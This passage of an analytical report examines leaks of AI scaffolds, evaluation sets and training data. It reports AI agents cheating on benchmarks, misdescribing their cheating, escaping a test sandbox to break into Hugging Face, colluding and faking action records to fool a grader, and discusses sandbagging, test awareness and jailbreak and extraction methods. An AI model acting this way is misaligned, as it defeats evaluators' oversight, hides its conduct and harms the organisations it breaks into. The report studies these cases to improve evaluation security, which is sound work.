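One likely reason is that GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands, so it needed less help from PI. The best scaffold for one model can therefore be a poor choice for another, and an average over models would hide this. Claude Code was not always the best scaffold even for Claude: it led the best alternative by 3.5 and 1.1 points on two other benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4.

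A stolen scaffold may also work less well with a model that wasn't trained to use it. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. If a company has trained its model to work with its own scaffold, part of the benefit is in the model's weights, which stolen code does not include. A rival could train its own model to use the copied scaffold, but that takes more work and computing power.

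### RAND's concern about cheap improvements

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND warn that small teams, or even individuals, could use scaffolding to get more from public models. Building a scaffold is cheaper and simpler than training a new model. Fan and colleagues' results support this concern when the model is weak. For example, having the agent keep an explicit plan raised their smallest model's success on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%. A group that can run only a small model could therefore gain a lot from a good scaffold.

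That group does not need to steal a scaffold. Hu and colleagues' scores on ProgramBench show that a proprietary scaffold may add little to the public alternatives. Their NanoHarness is a modest set of additions to mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | NanoHarness | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52.33 | 51.68 | 50.25 | 42.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.76 | 52.48 | 51.35 | 45.14 |

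Switching from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code would add 9.45 points with the Qwen model and 7.62 with the DeepSeek model. But OpenCode, which anyone can download, provides nearly all of that gain, scoring only 0.65 and 0.28 points below Claude Code. The marginal harm of a leak is closer to these last two figures, which are small enough to be due to chance.

Scaffolds are also becoming easier to build. Barbaste and colleagues published a minimal working scaffold in 90 lines of code. They describe another system that starts with little more than a command line and improves its own scaffold. The system scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and the resulting scaffold also helped models from other families.

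A leaked scaffold soon lacks the product's newest features and fixes, but it isn't necessarily less capable. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted between 10 and 18 releases a week for four of the five agents they examined. Yet when Liu and Han ran a year-old release of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, it came within one task of the current release on the 45 hard tasks. A company therefore can't count on a leaked scaffold becoming useless, but keeping its newest version secret may also protect little.

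Better models may reduce the value of a scaffold more than new scaffold releases do. In leaderboard results that Hu and colleagues collected, OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. On ProgramBench, however, only the strongest models consistently benefited from the more elaborate scaffold, so a scaffold that adds little today could add more with a better model.

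### Scaffolds for cyberattacks and biology

A scaffold built for cyberattacks or biology could be more dangerous to leak than the ones tested above. Those experiments mostly measure ordinary programming, for which good public scaffolds exist. A company that tests its models' hacking ability may build a private scaffold that contains its experts' methods, along with tools and checks chosen for hacking. An attacker who obtained it could skip much of the trial and error that went into it.

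Hu and colleagues' experiments give some indirect support for this. Subagents designed for a particular task improved results, while general ones made them worse. In one case, the agent had to recreate jq, a program for processing data. With mini-SWE-agent, it examined the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while with NanoHarness it examined the original 43 times and passed 68%. If knowing what to examine matters as much in hacking, a specialised scaffold could add a good deal to a public model's hacking ability.

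Computer attacks also suit a scaffold's cycle of checking and retrying. The scaffold can run an attempted attack on a copy of the target software, return the result to the model, and repeat this many times without human help. In biology, a scaffold could automatically check a proposed genetic sequence, which might catch some of the errors that misled the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. But the scaffold could not give them the manual skill to keep cells alive, and each real experiment would still take time and materials.

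Results from programming may be a poor guide to other fields. In Li and colleagues' tests, the model Kimi K3 scored 24.8 points higher with the openJiuwen scaffold than with PI on 19 life-science tasks, but 2.3 points lower on 18 computing and mathematics tasks. The tests covered ordinary professional work with general scaffolds, so they do not measure anyone's ability to make a weapon.

RAND advises judging an insight that serves one capability by that capability's risks and benefits. For a specialised scaffold, a company can measure part of the risk by running a public model on the dangerous task several times in the best public scaffold and several times in its own. If its own scaffold makes the model much better at the task, the company should limit access to the code even if it publishes the rest of its agent.

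## Evaluation sets: SWE-bench Verified and the Hugging Face intrusion

A company can measure how much a private scaffold adds to a dangerous skill only if the model has not already seen the test answers. A leaked evaluation set does harm when people rely on the test's results. A model that has had access to the answers looks more capable than it is, and one that recognises a safety test may look safer than it is. The set itself gives its holder no model to run, no password and usually no new ability.

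Companies use such results to decide how to release a model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Claude Fable 5, for general use, has filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 runs without those filters and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". When a model is that close to the threshold, small errors in the tests could affect the release decision.

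### What three models remembered of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug reports that researchers have used to compare many scaffolds. The reports come from 12 open-source Python projects whose programmers had already fixed the bugs. The reports, fixes and tests were all public, in repositories that many AI companies use as training data, so a model could learn the answers without a leak.

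OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and used it to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The first signs of contamination came from OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter named "edit_only", which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web software being fixed, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

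OpenAI then tested whether its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized fixes. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the task's number, description, official fix and hidden tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal what it had memorized. It could change the instructions and the question, and write the opening words of the answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the tested model had revealed. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

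All three models had memorized some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 identified the right file and function and produced the exact two-line fix when given part of a bug report's title. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced four lines of code that a fix had removed, along with the programmer's comment above them. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, when given only a task's number.

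OpenAI published examples rather than a count of the tasks each model remembered, so its audit doesn't show how many points memory added to any model's score. Reciting a fix under 15 turns of pressure doesn't prove that a model uses that memory when it is simply asked to repair the bug. The "edit_only" case is better evidence that a model does, because GPT-5.2 recalled the detail while solving the task.

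### Flawed tests in the same benchmark

The audit also found faults in the tasks themselves, separate from the problem of memory. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in the tests or the description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

The most common problem, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests require a function called "get_annotation". That name doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for functions that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

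The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which its model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could honestly pass any of them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record at the time of 80.9%.

Flawed tests, which lower models' scores, and remembered answers, which raise them, can affect the same task. A programmer who has never seen the Pylint fix has no reason to choose the name "get_annotation", but a model that remembers the fix can reproduce the name. OpenAI found evidence that models had an advantage on vaguely described tasks they had seen in training, and concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected this exposure.

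### How remembered answers change a score

Suppose a model can solve 300 of 500 tasks, or 60%, without having seen the fixes, and has also memorized the fixes for 100 tasks, spread evenly over the easy and the hard ones. It would have solved 60 of those 100 anyway, so memorization adds 40, and the score rises to 340, or 68%. With the same even spread, a model that can solve a share *p* of the tasks unaided and has memorized a share *c* will score *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). The score rises more if the memorized fixes are mostly for tasks the model can't otherwise solve, reaching 80% if all 100 are.

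A rival that solves 65% without having memorized any answers would rank below this model in either case. If the test measures a dangerous skill and the company restricts any model that scores above 65%, it will restrict a model whose real ability is below the limit. That mistake costs money but does not endanger the public. Inflated scores are more dangerous when they belong to the public models a company uses as its baseline, because a new model may then seem to add little to what people can already do when it adds a lot.

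An evaluator who knew which 100 fixes the model remembered could leave those tasks out. The model would then solve 240 of the remaining 400, which is 60% again. In practice, the evaluator has to guess which fixes those are. *Benchmark Contamination*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic made that guess for SWE-bench. A Claude model compared each submitted fix with the official one and estimated the probability that the model under test had remembered the official fix. Copied code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, while similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not.

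According to *Section 6*, from the same notes, Mythos Preview kept its lead on SWE-bench however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious answers. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination. Anthropic was still reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, four months after OpenAI advised other companies to stop doing so.

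The two companies' findings are compatible. A new model can be a real improvement on an older one even if memory has raised both their scores. But Anthropic's filter may miss cases where a model remembers one crucial name and writes the rest of the fix itself, so the absolute scores may still be too high. Memory distorts comparisons of scaffolds, such as Liu and Han's, less when the model stays the same, because the same memorized material is available with each scaffold.

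### Looking up the answers during the test

An agent with tools can also find answers while taking a test, even if the test is newer than the model. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes what the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found when it used an AI tool to search its old test records for this kind of cheating. Staff checked each case of successful cheating that the tool reported.

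| Benchmark | Tasks | How models passed without doing the task | Models | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found answers or walkthroughs online | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a newer version of the code | o3 (2 cases) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Satisfied the tests without a real fix | o4-mini (5 cases) | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | 15 | Disrupted the target without using the intended flaw | Five models | 4.8% |

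The shares are minimums, since the tool may have missed some cases. Cybench consists of challenges from past hacking competitions, where competitors have to find a secret string called a flag. People often publish their solutions afterwards, and CAISI found GPT-5 downloading one of these walkthroughs, searching it for text in the flag's format and submitting the result. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install the software they needed, and o3 used it to read how the project's programmers had fixed the bug.

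Agents can still cheat with the internet turned off. CAISI found that agents had got a Cybench answer from a configuration file accidentally left within their reach. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a server through a particular known flaw, includes private tasks but still had the highest rate of cheating in the table. For instance, GPT-4o kept sending a server random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader counted this as a success. This worked because of a weakness in the grading, so the model did not need to have seen the answer.

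Cheating can inflate scores much more than CAISI's figures suggest. LayerLens' *The Setup Shapes the Score* reports that 37.1% of the passes it examined on Cybench relied on public walkthroughs. Counting only honest solutions lowered the pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. LayerLens has a commercial interest in evaluation. Its figure also isn't directly comparable with CAISI's, because it is a share of passes, while CAISI's is a share of all runs, including many by older models that never found a walkthrough. Even so, a test is a poor measure of hacking ability if more than a third of its passes rely on solutions found online.

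Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. In hacking tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), all five models examined for cheating tried it, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of its runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no tendency for more capable models to try more often. On Cybench, though, CAISI found that only two of the newer and more capable models had succeeded. More capable models may therefore be better at cheating without trying it more often.

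AISI could not rely on the models to report what they had done. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI's staff therefore read the records of its published tests, and they believe that no undetected cheating has inflated the results. In one record, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

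### What OpenAI's agents were looking for at Hugging Face

Something similar happened on a far larger scale in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test called ExploitGym. They turned out to be the AI intruder whose actions Hugging Face analysed with GLM-5.2.

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI runs the test on models before release to find out what they can do and which safeguards they need, so it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's runs had never been solved by any model, so some of them may be impossible. Those 198 tasks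 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The agents used previously unknown software flaws to get out of their test environment and onto the internet, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

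The agents obtained test material. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists two private CyberGym files, a 16 MB archive and a 731 MB file. The agents also took four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and some of its credentials.

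Test sets, like source code, are easy to steal. Even the larger file takes only about six seconds to copy at 1 gigabit per second. The agents uploaded an encrypted copy of the smaller archive to a public Hugging Face page. If they had left it unencrypted, any company collecting training data from the site could have picked it up, and the test might have become useless for evaluating later models.

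Accounts of the agents' purpose differ. Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the solutions. OpenAI (2026) gave a similar explanation on 21 July, when it announced that its models were responsible. It described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and wrote that they had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database.

In August, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how ExploitGym's grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right answer to any task. They were reluctant to submit these answers because they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the grader would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the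 wrong way. METR and Redwood told Forlini that nearly all of the agents' effort had gone into making their answers look legitimate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The later explanation is more convincing on motive. Hugging Face could see the agents' commands and the files they opened, which included test material, but Wijk and colleagues also had about 1,300 records containing the agents' reasoning. There was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. They warn that it made mistakes and that they could not rule out deception. But their conclusion also fits the order of events, since agents that could already generate every flag had little use for an answer key.

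The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version did not read the records, so they could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags. The break-in does not seem to have taught them anything useful about the grader either. Many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test shut them down, and nobody knows what they would have submitted.

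A perfect score would at least have looked suspicious, because no model had solved more than 700 of the 898 tasks (78%), honestly or by cheating. OpenAI similarly noticed contamination in GPT-5.2 when the model passed tasks that should have been almost impossible. An evaluator could include a few impossible tasks to help detect contamination or cheating. But as both OpenAI and AISI found, an impossible task also gives a persistent agent a reason to look for a way around the test, so this is safe only in a very secure environment.

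Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the flags. Publishing the formula for generating them does no harm if the formula also depends on a secret number that the evaluator chooses. The agents could use the formula because the test ran with the default number, which was public. OpenAI could easily have chosen a new secret number for each run, which would have kept the agents from calculating the flags but would not have stopped them from trying to get out.

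The ExploitGym scores from those runs would have been worthless as a measure of how well the models exploit the specified flaws. But the break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability, and OpenAI treated it as such. An evaluator who discovers cheating should discard the score but keep the record of how the model cheated, which may reveal more about its abilities than the test would have.

### When a model recognises a safety test

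In many safety tests, which have no answer key, the evaluator puts the model in a situation where it could deceive someone or misuse its access, and watches what it does. If such a scenario leaks, a model may learn to recognise it. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of ordinary situations of the kind being tested. If it recognises half of the test scenarios and behaves perfectly in those, the test will show bad behaviour in only 5%.

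Models often recognise tests. Anthropic calls Mythos 5's rates of awareness of being tested or graded "significant, and not always verbalized", so reading the model's reasoning will not catch every case. The blog Live in the Future cites a measurement of this unspoken awareness in Claude. The model appeared to notice it was being tested on 26% of SWE-bench problems, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. According to the blog, nobody had measured whether this awareness changed Claude's performance.

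Anthropic has some evidence that a model's awareness of being graded can change its behaviour. The company found that this awareness increased in Mythos 5 during training and was lower in deployment settings. When researchers suppressed it inside the model, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. A test can therefore give a somewhat misleading picture of how the model acts elsewhere, though this evidence does not come close to showing that the model hides dangerous behaviour during tests.

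The ExploitGym agents show more clearly how knowledge of a test can affect behaviour. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed an interest in tampering with their records, because they believed the grader would inspect them. About 7% of the records contained faked actions, all apparently small trials. The investigators saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than the grader, but the published description of a safeguard against cheating had still led the agents to work on concealment.

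A model that recognizes a test of its ability to help with weapons could also deliberately do badly, making it look less dangerous than it is. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 included checks for it.

None of this evidence shows that a model recognized a safety test because the test had leaked. A model may notice that a new scenario is artificial, for example because an important secret is too easy to find. Keeping scenarios private removes only one clue, but it is an important one, because a model that has trained on a scenario may also have trained on discussions of how it was supposed to respond. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by also studying real use, as Anthropic did with reports and automated monitoring from Mythos 5's pilot use. Nobody wrote those situations in advance, so they could not have leaked.

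### Test questions that are dangerous in themselves

A leaked biology test might help someone make a weapon, whereas a leaked set of bug reports would only make some scores unreliable. To find out whether a model could assist an attacker, evaluators need questions about the steps at which people usually fail, and correct answers for grading the model. Answers checked by experts would help an attacker avoid some of the mistakes that AI models made in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

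The questions may be worth protecting even without the answers, since they show which problems specialists consider hardest. A leaked question that only tests textbook knowledge would give an attacker almost nothing new, but one based on a specialist's unpublished experience could save them months of failed experiments.

Leaking a hacking test can also be dangerous, because the official solution to a task may be a working attack. Test designers generally use known flaws, which limits the danger, but attackers can still exploit these flaws until users receive the fix, as the Firefox attacks that Epoch AI described show.

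An evaluator can repair a test by replacing a leaked question, but outsiders will still have what they learned from the old one. Dangerous questions and their answers therefore need much stricter protection than ordinary ones, and evaluators have good reason to store them separately. Evaluators can still publish the test's general subject, grading method and scores.

### Keeping tests private and still letting others check them

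OpenAI recommends two easy protections for tests published online. The author can put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every file so that AI companies can find the files and remove them from their training data. The author can also password-protect the files to keep web scrapers from reading them.

Canary strings work only if companies cooperate, and they protect only the copies that contain them. They could not have protected SWE-bench Verified, because its bug fixes were already in the projects' own repositories without canary strings. A password stops a simple web scraper, but if the author posts it next to the download for researchers' convenience, an agent that can read and follow instructions can use it too. Encryption is much stronger, provided that only approved people hold the key and it never enters the environment where the agent works.

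When answers are already online, the evaluator can restrict what the agent sees during the test. Anthropic's system card includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions listed among its search tests. A blocklist leaves the rest of the web open, including copies the evaluator hasn't found. Cutting off internet access is safer but can prevent agents from installing software they need. OpenAI tried to solve this by letting agents install packages only through an internal server, but the agents got out through that server.

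A more thorough solution is to write new tasks instead of collecting them from public sources. For GDPval, a test of professional work, specialists write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. New tasks stay out of training data only as long as nobody publishes or steals them, so they must also be stored securely. The CyberGym files on Hugging Face were private, but OpenAI's agents still took them after obtaining the site's own credentials.

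A serious disadvantage of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the test for mistakes. Anyone could read the Pylint task and see that its tests required a name that wasn't in the bug report. An updated version of CVE-Bench closes loopholes that models had used to cheat. A private test may keep such faults for years, and when a company reports its score on a test only it has seen, everyone else has to take the result on trust.

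As a compromise, the evaluator can replace the questions regularly, keeping the current ones private and publishing the old ones so that others can check their quality. If the new questions are as hard as the old ones, a sudden drop in a model's score suggests that it had memorized the old answers. The score of the model in the example above would fall from 68% to 60%. But good questions are expensive, and careful review does not catch every fault. Three experts checked each problem considered for SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI still found 82 faulty ones among the 500 that passed.

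Another option is to publish only part of a test. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro and reports results on its public portion, where it found rarer and milder contamination than in SWE-bench Verified and no model that could recite a complete fix. An evaluator who also has a private portion of equal difficulty can compare the two scores. A much higher score on the public portion would suggest contamination.

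Trusted third parties can keep the questions from both the public and the company whose model they are testing. Government bodies such as CAISI and AISI could do this, especially for dangerous material that the company does not need to see. But a hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer receives every question the evaluator sends. The evaluator needs an agreement that the company will not store the questions or train on them, and ideally some way to check.

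Outsiders also need access to the records of what a model did, since a score looks the same whether the model solved the task or found the answer online. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so independent tests are not automatically reliable. In the ExploitGym case, Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and spent six days on its premises. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they could state whether it had removed anything important. With that access, they corrected the company's first explanation of its agents' goals.

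## Training data: memorized text, exposed databases and contractor breaches

AI companies pay specialists to write training examples and test questions, often through outside firms that serve several competitors. The rest of the training data is mostly text from the web, along with material for safety training and, at some companies, customers' conversations. Outsiders can get this data by copying the files or, to a lesser extent, by getting a finished model to reproduce it.

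### Who is harmed by each kind of data

| Data | Who is mainly harmed by a leak | How |
|---|---|---|
| Text collected from the web | Authors, and people the text describes | Their work or private details spread further |
| Examples and ratings written by experts | The company that paid for them | A rival gets expensive work for nothing and sees how the company trains its models |
| Safety training examples | The public | An attacker may learn which harmful requests the model handles badly |
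| Logs of users' conversations | The users | Strangers read what users told a chatbot in private |

A leak of web text can also hurt the company in court by showing whose work it copied. If expert-written data leaks through a breach at a firm that recruits the experts, the breach can also hurt them, because the firm holds their identity documents and interview recordings.

### How text comes back out of a model

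A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. It usually picks up general patterns, but it learns some passages so well that it gives their exact wording a very high probability. Researchers call this memorization. In the usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training text and check whether it produces the other 50 (about 38 words).

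The probability that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in the passage. If it assigns each correct token a 99% probability, it reproduces a 50-token passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts. A model must therefore have memorized a passage very well to reproduce it reliably, and long passages are harder to extract in a single attempt than short ones.

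Researchers first demonstrated training-data extraction on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). Such early attacks recovered hundreds of exact training passages, some rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Later work found that larger models memorize more, and that models are more likely to memorize a passage the more often it appears in the training data.

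*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) extended the attack to ChatGPT and 17 other models. ChatGPT's training as a conversational assistant normally kept it from simply continuing a text, so the researchers asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and began printing training text, including one exact passage of just over 4,000 characters.

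*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training passages. For a model trained on a billion passages, that would be one million to 100 million memorized passages.

A model can produce a passage that matches its training data without having memorized it. For example, it can complete a standard legal notice it has never seen, because such notices are all alike. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares the probability of a suspected passage with the probabilities of similar texts that were not in the training data, and counts the passage as memorized only if its probability is clearly higher.

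### Books recovered from four commercial models

For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States.

The researchers first gave each model the opening words of a book, usually part of its first sentence, and told it to continue the original text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak called Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the instruction, such as shuffling words or replacing letters with similar-looking symbols, until one version works. If the model's answer roughly matched the book, they repeatedly asked it to continue, without giving it any more of the book's text. They counted only nearly exact passages of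 at least 100 words.

The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book. The cost covers the requests to continue.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
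| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a check, the researchers tested all four models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after their training data ended. None could continue it, as expected if the other results came from memory.

These are some of the most favourable cases for extraction. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open-weight model was already known to have memorized, and most of their attempts still recovered 10% or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it may have memorized more than it output. It sometimes refused a request and later complied with the same one.

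Fairly simple changes got past the safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped refusing when the researchers cut the maximum length of each reply from 1,000 tokens to 250. Google's service sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about copied material, but did so less often when the researchers limited the model's reasoning and asked it to "Continue without citation metadata". The companies had 90 days' warning before publication, and the method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

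### What an outsider gains by extracting text

The results give a rival almost nothing it could not get elsewhere; a copy of *Harry Potter*, for example, costs far less than $119.97. The results matter mainly for copyright law, since courts are considering whether memorized text counts as an illegal copy.

Private text is more worrying, but it is harder to extract deliberately. An outsider who wants a particular person's medical record usually doesn't have its first sentence to use as a prompt. The 2023 attack didn't need one, but the attacker couldn't choose what came out. A record that appears once in the training data is also less likely to be memorized than a famous book that appears many times. Still, the early attacks recovered sensitive text, and a company with billions of documents can't check each one for private details.

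Extraction gets easier when the attacker can change the model or run it privately. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers retrained ChatGPT on new data to weaken its restraints, then got it to print parts of *New York Times* articles it had already memorized. The paper predicts that the same method could plausibly reveal a great deal of undiscovered memorization in leading models.

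An attacker who has the weights can also control how the program chooses each token. Ahmed and colleagues note that earlier researchers used this control to reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. Someone who steals a model's weights therefore also gets some of its training data, and can extract it with no filter to block them.

### DeepSeek's open database

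Copying files is much more efficient than extracting their contents from a model. In January 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Wiz found it within minutes by listing DeepSeek's public web addresses and noticing two unusual open ports (numbered entry points to a server), which led to the database and let Wiz query it from a browser.

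One table held more than a million log entries, starting on 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. One chat may produce many entries, so there may have been fewer than a million conversations. Outsiders could also take full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might have been able to read passwords and other files on the server. Wiz did not try to read those files. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

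There is no documented case of the exposure harming anyone. CPO Magazine reports no clear sign of abuse but considers it very possible that someone else found the database before Wiz, since an ordinary scan was enough to find it. DeepSeek could replace the exposed keys but could not take back any copied chats.

Conversations also reach strangers through features that work as designed. People using Meta's AI app published highly personal chats to a public feed without realising it, and Google then indexed them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI withdrew a similar sharing option from ChatGPT, calling it a short-lived experiment.

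Training also lets more people read users' chats. Contract workers who reviewed chats to improve Meta's AI told Business Insider that they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025). Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has yet established whether this is true, but each extra company with access to the logs is another place they can leak from.

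### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In late March 2026, it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which first compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for security problems, and used it to get the credentials of a maintainer of the LiteLLM library. The group then published two malicious versions of the library. They were available for only about 40 minutes, but any computer that installed one would send its passwords and keys to the attackers.

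The extortion gang Lapsus$ later claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, and published samples. According to court filings and the hackers' claims, as reported by The Next Web, the data consisted of 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. If that is right, the thieves copied several times the volume of a very large model's weights. Copying that much data at 1 gigabit per second would take about nine hours.

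Mercor (2026) gave a milder account in June, announcing that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts and that it had no evidence of fraud. An early lawsuit put the number of people exposed at more than 40,000. Both statements may be true, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. But the small percentage doesn't reduce the harm to someone whose Social Security number or face scan is among the stolen files. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Mercor denies the allegations.

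It is much less clear whether the thieves got any AI company's training secrets. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, said reports that they had taken customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed. Mercor says the effect on customers was very limited because many of them do this work on their own platforms. Meta still paused its work with Mercor and later ended it, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Other customers were evidently less alarmed. In July, Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported that Mercor was in talks with investors at twice its valuation of the previous October.

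Information taken from Mercor reportedly also helped outsiders get into a restricted model. In April, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. A small group in a private online chat gained access on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that the group guessed the model's location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor.

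The group needed a credential as well as the guessed address. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. Security should never depend on an address that people can guess, but the case shows how details from one supplier can help someone misuse access through another.

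### What expert-written data is worth to a rival

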